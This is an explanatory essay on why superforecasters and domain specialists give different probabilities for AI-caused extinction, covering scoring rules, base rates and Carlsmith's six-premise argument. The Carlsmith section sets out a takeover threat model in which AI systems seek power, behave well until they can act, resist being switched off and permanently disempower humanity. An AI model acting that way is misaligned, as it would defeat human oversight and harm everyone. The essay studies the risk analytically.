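# Why domain specialists and generalist forecasters weigh mechanistic arguments differently

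## Two groups of forecasters and two ways of forecasting

Governments, companies and charities need estimates of how likely new technology is to cause various disasters so they can decide how much to spend on preventing them. Two groups of people supply these estimates. Domain specialists have professional or research knowledge of the subject, as a virologist has of engineered pathogens or a machine-learning researcher of artificial intelligence (AI). Generalist forecasters make predictions about many subjects, from elections to oil prices, without special training in any of them. The most studied generalists are "superforecasters", who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Specialists and superforecasters often give very different probabilities for the same risk.

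AI is the best-known case. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists worked on the same questions. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median superforecaster put the probability at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. With some eight billion people alive, those figures imply roughly 30 million and 240 million expected deaths, so a government that believed the specialists would have reason to spend much more on prevention.

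### How to score a probability

A probability forecast is a number expressing how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. A single forecast can rarely be called right or wrong. If it rains after a forecaster gave rain a 30% chance, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. Researchers therefore score forecasts and average the scores over many questions.

The most common method is the Brier score. For each possible outcome, take the probability that the forecaster gave it, subtract it from 1 if the outcome happened or from 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the sum of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, illustrate it with the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2016. Suppose a forecaster gives Assad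 a 60% chance of staying and a 40% chance of going:

- Assad stays: (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32
- Assad goes: (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72

(The chapter gives 0.16 and 0.36, the scores under a common variant that counts only one of the two outcomes.) Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has probability *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the average score is 2[*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²], which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

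The Brier score works well for questions like the one about Assad and badly for extinction. If humanity is still here in 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% will score about 0.00003 and the specialists' 3% about 0.0018, a negligible difference on a scale that runs to 2. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a logarithmic score for such questions, calculated as the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who calls something impossible and then sees it happen loses at most 2 points under the Brier rule and can recover, but scores minus infinity under the logarithmic rule.

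Even with a better formula, one question is too few to show which group's figure is closer to the truth. With a hundred independent risks, each as likely as AI extinction, a true figure of 3% would mean about three disasters and about a 5% chance of none. A true figure of 0.38% would mean about a 68% chance of none. So even if all hundred ended well, the result would only just begin to suggest that the specialists' figure is too high.

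### The outside view and the inside view

The two groups also tend to forecast in different ways, which psychologists call the outside view and the inside view. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the particulars of the case, such as the plan, the people involved, and the steps that would lead to the outcome. A forecaster who takes the outside view first sets those particulars aside, finds a set of comparable past cases (a reference class), and asks how often the outcome occurred among them (the base rate). Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision-makers lean heavily towards the inside view. They treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

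The standard illustration comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's own career, and he recounts it in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he convinced officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course on judgment and decision making. The team writing the textbook included experienced teachers, some psychology students and Seymour Fox, a curriculum specialist who was dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed syllabus, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Each member then wrote down how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. Kahneman asked Fox how long other teams had taken from the same point. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

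People usually tell this story as a success for the outside view, and it is one, but the base rate came from Fox, the team's only curriculum specialist. A few minutes earlier, Fox had estimated about two years, like everyone else, without thinking to use the record he remembered. Specialists tend to take the inside view, but they don't have to, because they often know the past cases better than any generalist does.

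The story also has two features that a forecast of AI extinction lacks. Fox could recall a good number of earlier teams that had attempted nearly the same task, and the team was forecasting its own success, where detail makes people more optimistic. When people forecast a disaster, detail can make them more pessimistic. A mechanistic argument, which holds that an outcome is likely because a stated chain of causes would produce it, is the inside view of a risk. The more carefully someone has worked out how AI systems might escape human control, the more likely that outcome may come to seem. Whether the extra confidence is justified depends on the quality of the argument, which the story doesn't help us judge.

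### Who counts as a superforecaster, and who as a specialist

The superforecasters came out of a contest that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to forecast world events, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin in each of the four years. The project recruited several thousand volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and word of mouth. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* mentions a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer among them. Everyone needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to take tests of psychology and political knowledge. About 83% were men and 74% were US citizens.

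Together, the volunteers estimated probabilities for more than 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the typical question as geopolitical, more than a month but less than a year ahead, and with a reasonable answer between 10% and 90%. At the end of each year, the researchers ranked everyone by accuracy, named the top 2% superforecasters (60 people in the first year), and put them in teams with one another for the next year.

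A selection like this could easily pick out lucky guessers, whose accuracy would then fall back towards the average. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row. Kokotajlo found that some slipped, with roughly 70% keeping the title from one year to the next. Across all the volunteers, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. These results are far too steady for luck, though they reflect both talent and the help that elite teams gave their members. Kokotajlo also calculates that a forecaster who is 80% sure each time and right 80% of the time scores 0.32, around the middle of this field, while one who is 93% sure and right 93% of the time scores about 0.13, close to the very best.

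*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), by the project's researchers, describes the best forecasters as good at inductive reasoning, open-minded and knowledgeable about politics. According to Mellers and colleagues, the behaviour that best predicted accuracy was how often people revised their forecasts. The researchers also gave some of the volunteers a short course that taught them to consider several reference classes before looking at what was special about the event.

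None of this shows that generalists beat specialists on the specialists' own subjects. The Association for Psychological Science repeats a well-known claim that superforecasters were almost 30% more accurate than career intelligence officers. That figure seems to come from a comparison with a prediction market (where people bet on future events) inside the intelligence agencies. Nobody has published whether the analysts who traded there were forecasting events in the countries they worked on, so an expert on the Horn of Africa may well have been betting on the rouble.

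The XPT organisers chose domain specialists by their publications and work history. They wrote to university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants, with a third to settle disagreements, and the organisers took 80, of whom 32 worked on AI. Seniority varied a lot. The 14 specialists in biological risk included eight graduate students and one professor, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biology results with the institute and warns against treating the group as a representative sample of their field. The XPT's superforecasters had instead qualified through forecasting contests, either by earning the title in the Good Judgment Project or by doing very well in later short-range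 contests run by Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of it.

The organisers chose the superforecasters for measured accuracy and the specialists for knowledge. They did not require a forecasting record from the specialists or expertise in AI from the superforecasters, and in principle one person could meet both standards.

### When there is nothing to count and no early answer

The extinction questions in the XPT were very different from the ones on which superforecasters made their name. The horizon was 78 years instead of a few months, and the answers were mostly far below 10%. Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem fairly predictable up to about two years ahead and much less so at five, ten or twenty.

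No technology has ever wiped out humanity, but that record is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Mellers and colleagues call events like human extinction unique risks, with no reference class. They also report the opposing view that every event is unique in some respect, so the forecast depends on how the forecaster chooses the reference class. For AI, one could count past technologies, past wars, or species that died out when a more capable species arrived, and these would give very different figures.

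The XPT also lacked quick feedback. A forecaster in the IARPA contest found out within months whether an approach was working and could change it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that only 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes when the institute checked the tournament's accuracy, and all 38 were short-term questions on matters such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks. Karger and colleagues cite earlier work by Tetlock in which people whose feedback was far off made bolder, more theory-driven forecasts. Their partial remedy is reciprocal scoring, in which organisers split skilled forecasters into separate teams, ask each team to predict the other's median answer, and score the predictions immediately. The method gives people a reason to think hard about the year 2100, but two teams that share a mistake will still score well.

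The tournament offers some support for Tetlock's finding. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This is consistent with people making bolder forecasts when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result, but also with a sincere belief that AI is fairly safe for now and dangerous later.

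Very small probabilities are hard to elicit. When the institute changed how it asked the general public about existential risk, the median estimate fell from 5% to one in 15 million. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Superforecasters and specialists have more practice with numbers than the public does, but the way a question is asked probably affects their estimates too.

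### What could produce the gap

One possibility is that the two groups start from different numbers. Another is that they start from the same number and place different trust in the causal argument. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, makes it easy to see how these differ:

odds after the argument = odds before the argument × strength of the argument

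Here an argument's "strength" means how many times more likely one would be to meet an argument this good if the disaster were coming than if it were not. The specialists' median of 3% is about 0.031 in odds, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 0.0038. If both groups think the argument for AI extinction multiplies the odds by about four, the superforecasters must have started near 0.1% and the specialists near 0.8%. If both groups started at 0.1%, the superforecasters still multiply the odds by about four, but the specialists multiply them by about 31. The medians fit both accounts equally well. To find out which is true, one has to ask people what they started from, or show both groups the same new evidence and see how far each moves.

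The gap could also come from who joins each group. About 42% of the XPT's specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that counts preventing human extinction among its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who find the arguments about AI convincing are more likely to build a career around them and to sign up for a tournament on existential risk. The specialists' 3% may therefore reflect who volunteered as much as what AI researchers in general believe. The superforecasters may also be a selected group, because a contest made up of questions that close within a year probably favours people who expect most things to stay the same, and that expectation may be less reliable over 78 years. If selection explains most of the difference, recruiting differently could shrink or widen the gap even if nobody changed their forecast.

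## How a forecast is built from base rates

A generalist who has no theory of a subject can still forecast it by counting past events. In 2019 IARPA asked forecasters whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) quotes two of the answers. One forecaster wrote about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. Both remarks are relevant, but only the date can be used to calculate a probability.

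### From a count to a probability

The forecaster chooses a reference class, counts how often the event happened in it, and turns the count into a yearly rate. The forecaster then extends that rate over the period in question and adjusts for whatever is special about the case.

The spread of nuclear weapons is one example. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Each time, Tetlock listed 21 countries that might openly become nuclear powers. India and Pakistan did so in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. India was on the 1988 list and the other two were on both, so five of the 42 entries became nuclear powers within 25 years. That is 12%, or about 0.5% a year for each entry.

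To extend a yearly rate over a longer period, forecasters use this formula:

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Here *r* is the chance of the event in one year and *n* is the number of years. The chance of a quiet year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is that figure raised to the power *n*. Subtracting the result from 1 gives P, the chance of at least one event in *n* years. At 0.5% a year, a candidate has about a 5% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly chances would wrongly give 100%, and averaging them would wrongly give 1%.

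Most people raise their probability estimates too little when a forecast covers a longer period. A forecaster who puts a risk at 20% over five years should put it at 36% over ten and 67% over 25 if the yearly risk stays the same. When Tetlock's forecasters gave 10% or more for the first five years, their estimates for longer periods were mostly lower than this calculation gives.

The choice of reference class usually matters more than the formula. Tetlock and colleagues left out countries like Iceland and Fiji, which were never likely to build a nuclear bomb. If they had included all 200 or so countries both times, the same five events would have given a rate of about 1% over 25 years instead of 12%.

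### When the event has never happened

According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), nuclear weapons have been used in only one conflict, the Second World War. They were not used in any of the 79 years from 1946 to 2024. This gives a base rate of zero for those years, but nobody thinks nuclear use is impossible, so forecasters need a rule that gives a sensible estimate when the count is zero.

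Forecasters usually estimate a base rate with Laplace's rule of succession. If an event happened in *s* years out of *n*, the rule estimates its chance next year as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. The rule follows from Bayes' rule if the forecaster starts by treating every yearly rate between 0 and 100% as equally plausible. The Jeffreys variant adds half a year of each kind, which gives (*s* + ½)/(*n* + 1). After 79 years without the event, Laplace's rule gives 1/81, or 1.2% a year, and the Jeffreys variant gives 0.5/80, or 0.6%.

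The starting year matters as well:

| Count starts in | Years to 2024 | Years with nuclear use | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 80 | 1 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 1946 | 79 | 0 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1950, after the first Soviet test | 75 | 0 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up | 33 | 0 | 2.9% | 1.5% |

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends counting years from when the event first became much more likely. A forecast of the collapse of the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, should leave out the years before it was built. A nuclear war needs two nuclear powers, which suggests starting the count in 1950. There is also a reason to leave out the 1945 bombings of Japan. The Carnegie Endowment doubts that they have much bearing on today, partly because Japan did not know that nuclear weapons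 existed, so the threat of them could not have made it surrender.

The 1992 row shows a weakness of the rule. Someone who starts there because they think the world became safer when the Cold War ended gets the highest Laplace figure in the table, because a later start leaves fewer quiet years to count. The calculation doesn't include the reason for starting late.

Laplace's rule also starts from a strange assumption, a 50% chance of the event in the first year when there is no record at all. A forecaster who started at 1 in 21, and gave that estimate the weight of 21 imaginary years, would now be at 1 in 100. The starting assumption still makes a noticeable difference after eight decades because a run of years without an event carries little information. Even a true rate of 3.7% a year would produce 79 quiet years about one time in twenty.

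The length of a "trial" is another arbitrary choice. After one quiet year, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of the event in the next year if each year is a trial, but 48% if each month is. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a modified rule to deal with this. For nuclear weapons, the choice now makes almost no difference, since yearly and monthly trials both give about 1.2%.

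Forecasters should also be careful about combining Laplace's rule with the formula for P over long periods, because the formula gives a higher probability than Laplace's rule does. If the true annual rate is exactly 1/81, the chance of nuclear use within 80 years is 63%, while Laplace's rule gives 50%. The formula treats the rate as known, whereas under Laplace's rule each further quiet year is evidence that the rate is lower than it seemed.

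The forecaster then adjusts the starting number, and this adjustment can outweigh everything before it. In October 2022, eight months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the generalist forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%, according to the *Samotsvety nuclear risk update October 2022* (2022). Moving from 1.2% to 16% means multiplying the odds by about 15 because of the war and Russia's behaviour in it. The real multiplier was larger, since the 1.2% covers nuclear use by anybody, anywhere. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but that tells us little about whether 16% was reasonable. Generalists use the inside view too, but they usually try to bring it in late, as a correction to a number they already have.

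### "Nothing changes" and "the trend continues"

People sometimes describe the outside view as assuming that the future will be like the past. This could mean that the latest value will stay the same (a no-change forecast) or that the latest rate of change will continue (a trend forecast).

Suppose solar panels cost $100 each, the price has been falling by 10% a year, and the question is whether they will cost less than $70 in five years. A no-change forecast of $100 gives the answer no, while a trend forecast of $59 gives the answer yes. Neither forecast requires knowing how solar panels work. Someone sceptical of dramatic claims may slip into the no-change forecast without noticing that a sudden stop would be surprising for a quantity that has been moving steadily for years.

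For rare events, such as one of the 42 nuclear candidates changing status, the no-change forecast is that each country stays as it is, while the base rate is a 12% chance of change per country within 25 years. No-change is the better guess for any single country but a poor one for the whole list, because it implies that no new nuclear powers will appear. Tetlock and colleagues therefore scored their forecasts against both methods.

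### Why generalists trust the method

Much of the generalists' confidence in base rates goes back to Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In the study behind it, about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). For each prediction, they divided ten points among the possible outcomes, usually three, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

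The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat all the experts and the simple rules. Gardner and Tetlock add that the experts' accuracy differed by style of thinking. Hedgehogs, Tetlock's name for experts who applied one big idea to everything, did worse than chance. Foxes, who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves, beat chance and occasionally the simple rules.

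Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the book's experts did. They say the book found that experts struggled to beat people from other fields, and struggled to beat base rates on leaders losing office, policy changes and economic indicators. In the discussion under Leech and Yagudin's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Leech points out that the "dilettantes" from other fields in the main experiment were academics with doctorates, and that undergraduates did far worse than the experts. So the study is good evidence that a specialist's extra knowledge of, say, Poland adds little to a general training in politics, but it provides much less evidence about people with no such training.

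The Good Judgment Project randomly chose which volunteers would take its training course, so it could test whether base rates can be taught. The course took less than an hour. Later versions were called CHAMPS KNOW, an acronym whose C stood for "comparison class", another term for reference class. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than those of untrained volunteers in each of the four years.

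In its first year, the project ran two courses. One taught base rates, averaging and common biases. The other taught people to look for the main causes at work, question their assumptions and think through best and worst cases. The base-rate course improved scores by 10% and the course on causes by 11%, a difference well within chance. The project combined the courses the next year, so the experiment never established that base rates work better than a careful look at causes, though it did show that either method is better than none.

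The volunteers' explanations of their forecasts contain more specific evidence for using comparison classes. In the fourth year, trained volunteers could tick boxes to show which of the course's principles they had used, and forecasts with the comparison-class box ticked were more accurate than most. Karvetski and colleagues call this evidence "far from decisive" because people are poor judges of how they reached a conclusion. They preferred to measure what forecasters wrote, so they trained a program on 200 explanations to recognise comparison words such as "last", "average" and "year".

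They applied the program to two groups. The first was 485 people who had answered questions in IARPA's 2019 tournament and were hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their use of comparison classes had a correlation of 0.18 with accuracy. The second was the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, including superforecasters, with 1,948 yearly records in total. Their correlation was 0.32, the highest of any feature of the writing they measured. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the differences in accuracy associated with using comparison classes, about 3% in the first group and 10% in the second.

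These effects are modest and may be inflated. Longer explanations scored higher on comparison classes, and people who write more may be trying harder, although accuracy correlated more strongly with comparison classes than with length. The program's scores may also reflect a general comfort with numbers. Weighing opposing arguments correlated with accuracy about as strongly as using comparison classes did, slightly more in the first group (0.20) and slightly less in the second (0.28). The use of comparison classes differed more between trained and untrained volunteers than between superforecasters and other trained teams, so something else probably makes superforecasters exceptional.

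The tournament evidence comes from short-range questions, and in 2019 70% of them were about politics and international relations.

### Do superforecasters beat specialists?

Leech and Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, looked for every study that compared generalist forecasters with specialists. They found surprisingly few such studies and thought most of them poor. They were 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that forecasters beat simple statistical models.

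Leech and Yagudin's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) traces the claim of a 30% advantage over intelligence analysts to an unpublished paper by Goldstein and colleagues. That paper compared an intelligence-agency prediction market with about twenty ways of combining forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. The best method beat the market by about 35%. It gave more weight to volunteers with good records and then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100%, but nobody adjusted the analysts' forecasts in the same way. When both groups used prediction markets, the volunteers' advantage was 10%, which was not statistically significant. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

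The winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment Inc. later confirmed to Yagudin that the paper had no superforecaster-only group, so it could not have measured how superforecasters compare with analysts.

The fairest comparison they found covered 217 questions about infectious disease. Experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average of the experts, and people who were both did best. The experts had volunteered to make forecasts, so they were probably better at it than most of their colleagues. The forecasters' advantage over experts in general may therefore be somewhat larger.

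The Institute for Progress article concludes that top forecasters have a small advantage over experts in the fields researchers have studied, such as politics, and that there is little evidence on how the best forecasters compare with the best experts. Leech and Yagudin also suspected, with 40% confidence, that expertise might matter more in technical fields like machine learning. The small advantage on short-range political questions is a reason to listen to superforecasters about AI extinction, but not a reason to ignore specialists.

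### Where the method breaks down

The deepest difficulty is that any event belongs to many classes, and its probability changes with the class, which is why the nuclear candidates' rate could be 12% or 1%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and have usually treated it as a defect of frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the other main theories also have the problem, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. In his view, the versions that seem to escape it are "no-theory" theories, which leave it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions. So a forecaster can't avoid the problem by saying that 3% is only a personal opinion, because the opinion still depends on which cases the forecaster thought comparable.

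Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that statistical tools can efficiently minimise the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for any single prediction. That may be part of why base rates do so well in tournaments with hundreds of questions. A forecast of human extinction is a single case, with no similar questions whose outcomes could show that the reference class was a bad choice.

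Even an accurate base rate treats all members of the class alike. A 12% rate gives Pakistan and Sweden the same chance of testing a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues compared their forecasters with a benchmark set to the actual rate at which countries went nuclear in each period, which nobody could have known in 1988. The specialists on nuclear proliferation still beat it, because they could tell which countries were more likely to go nuclear.

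A different kind of error arises when conditions change, because the formula for P assumes that every year carries the same risk. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, US intelligence was calling the risk "notable" from early December and later "very high". According to the Institute for Progress, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus did not put the chance of an invasion above 50% until mid-February, and on 18 February they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. Large invasions in Europe had been rare for decades, which probably helped keep their forecasts low. The intelligence agencies also had better information about what Russia was doing. One case proves little, but a base rate would be expected to mislead in cases like this.

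Whatever the reference class, a base rate for extinction has a further problem, because people can only look back over a past in which they survived. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 0.1% or 5%. The chance of surviving 80 years is 92% at the lower risk and under 2% at the higher. Normally, surviving 80 years would therefore favour the lower risk by about 56 to 1. But at either risk, anyone still alive to count would look back on 80 years of survival. Some philosophers conclude that our survival so far is weak evidence, or none, that the risk is low.

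Others disagree and treat survival as ordinary evidence of safety, because survival is much more likely in a safer world. By the same reasoning, a prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though he could not have wondered about it if he had died. Philosophers have not settled the question, and a forecaster's answer affects how much reassurance to take from the fact that no technology has destroyed humanity so far. The problem is much smaller for disasters that leave survivors. If somebody had used a nuclear weapon in 1983, there would almost certainly be people alive today who knew about it, so the 79 years without nuclear use are evidence about the risk of nuclear use, though much weaker evidence about the risk of a nuclear war that kills everyone.

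## How a forecast is built from a causal argument

When no reference class seems to fit, a forecaster can work from causes. The usual method is to list the events that would have to happen for a disaster to occur, estimate a probability for each, and multiply. The best-known forecast of this kind for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, loosely meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. People could survive such an event, so the term is broader than the XPT's "extinction". His deadline is also 30 years earlier, so his figures and the tournament's are only roughly comparable.

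### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI system that makes plans and understands its situation can usually get further with its objective if it has money and computing power and nobody can switch it off. If its objective differs from what its designers wanted, the system has a reason to take power from people, and perhaps to behave well until it can. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

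He divided the argument into six premises. The short names in the table come from a later survey about them.

| Premise | What must be true by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It is possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people | 65% |
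| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| High-impact failures | Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
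| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. The 40% for disempowerment, for instance, is the chance that people lose control for good in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. This allows the forecaster to multiply:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The running total is 52% after Incentives, 21% after Alignment difficulty, 14% after High-impact failures and 5% at the end.

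Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that avoids seeking power in the circumstances it meets, and they can train against visible misbehaviour, limit what the system can do and watch it closely. He therefore put Alignment difficulty at 40%. To explain why people might use risky systems anyway, he imagined chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines and win elections, so that anyone who refused their help would lose to someone who accepted it.

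He also expected "warning shots", smaller incidents that would alert people to the problem, and thought there was a fair chance that people would then fix it. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but a loss of that size is far less severe than the disempowerment of everybody.

Carlsmith had limited confidence in the total. When he put low and high values into the six premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, in a note that did not change the six original numbers.

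He also used the outside view. The scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He noted that most of the people he discussed AI with were worried about it, which probably affected his judgment in ways he couldn't fully correct. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers, so the 5% already includes some of the caution that generalists recommend.

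### What superforecasters and specialists thought of the premises

Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment Inc. $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report and make their own estimates. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters each worked through the premises on their own. Good Judgment labelled ten of them AI experts. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. Everyone had a last chance to change their forecasts in May 2023, and Good Judgment took the median of the final answers.

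Carlsmith had already published reviews by twelve other people, who answered a very similar survey. Most were AI safety researchers or philosophers. The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. The twelve were not a random sample of any profession. Eleven used Carlsmith's premises, though a few left some blank, and the table gives the medians of their answers.

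| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Eleven reviewers | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 2% | 0.3% | 1% |

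The medians in each column do not multiply exactly to the overall median, because the person with the median estimate for one premise seldom has the median estimate for the others. For example, the superforecasters' final medians for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but the median of their overall estimates was 1%.

On the first three premises, the superforecasters were at least as worried as the specialists. They thought that powerful AI systems that can plan would probably arrive, that people would want to build them, and that making them safe would probably be much harder than making them attractive to use. But the specialists thought a trillion-dollar failure was more likely than not, and gave even odds that such a failure would lead to humanity permanently losing power. The superforecasters put these probabilities at 25% and 5%.

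Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives a risk about 25 times lower than Carlsmith's, and Disempowerment accounts for most of the gap. Their answers to the first three premises would double his figure, but their answers to the other three would divide it by 2.6 (High-impact failures), 8 (Disempowerment) and 2.4 (Catastrophe). Carlsmith regards Catastrophe as largely a question of ethics, since a person could expect AI systems to take over and still think the future worth having. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% on that premise with his 95% would raise their product only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

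The breakdown also suggests that evidence about how well people contain misbehaving AI systems would bear on the disagreement much more directly than progress in AI, which cannot settle it alone. If everyone became certain of Timelines and Incentives, Carlsmith's figure would rise to about 10% and the superforecasters' product to about 0.3%, so the gap would grow.

The superforecasters with AI expertise were no more worried than the others. Working alone, the ten whom Good Judgment labelled AI experts had a median overall estimate of about 0.15%, against roughly 0.3% for the other eleven. The groups are too small for this difference to mean much, but there is no sign that subject knowledge alone raises estimates.

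The specialists' estimates differed from one another far more than their median differed from the superforecasters' median. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gave more than 77%. The table omits Soares because he used a three-step version of the argument. Including him raises the reviewers' overall median from 2% to about 3%.

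Some of the superforecasters may have misread the survey. One gave 40%, 15% and 10% for the last three premises and 15% overall, although that person's six answers multiply to only 0.4%. Another gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the same premises and 5% overall, although the six answers multiply to 0.007%. These look like running totals, in which each figure already includes the chance that the earlier premises hold. Most of the others evidently did multiply, but a few misreadings would lower the medians for the later premises and make the two groups seem further apart than they were.

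### Does every extra step lower the probability?

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts two ways of modelling the danger. In a conjunctive model, such as Carlsmith's with its six premises, several things must all happen. In a disjunctive model, any one of several things is enough, and the entry gives Soares as the example.

Sceptics of AI risk can appeal to the law that two events together can never be more likely than either one alone. Adding a required step to a forecast can therefore only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. People often break this law when they judge a story by how plausible it sounds, because each added detail makes the story more vivid, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Listing the steps and multiplying their probabilities is a sensible protection against it, and a detailed account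 of how AI might take over is the sort of story that needs this check.

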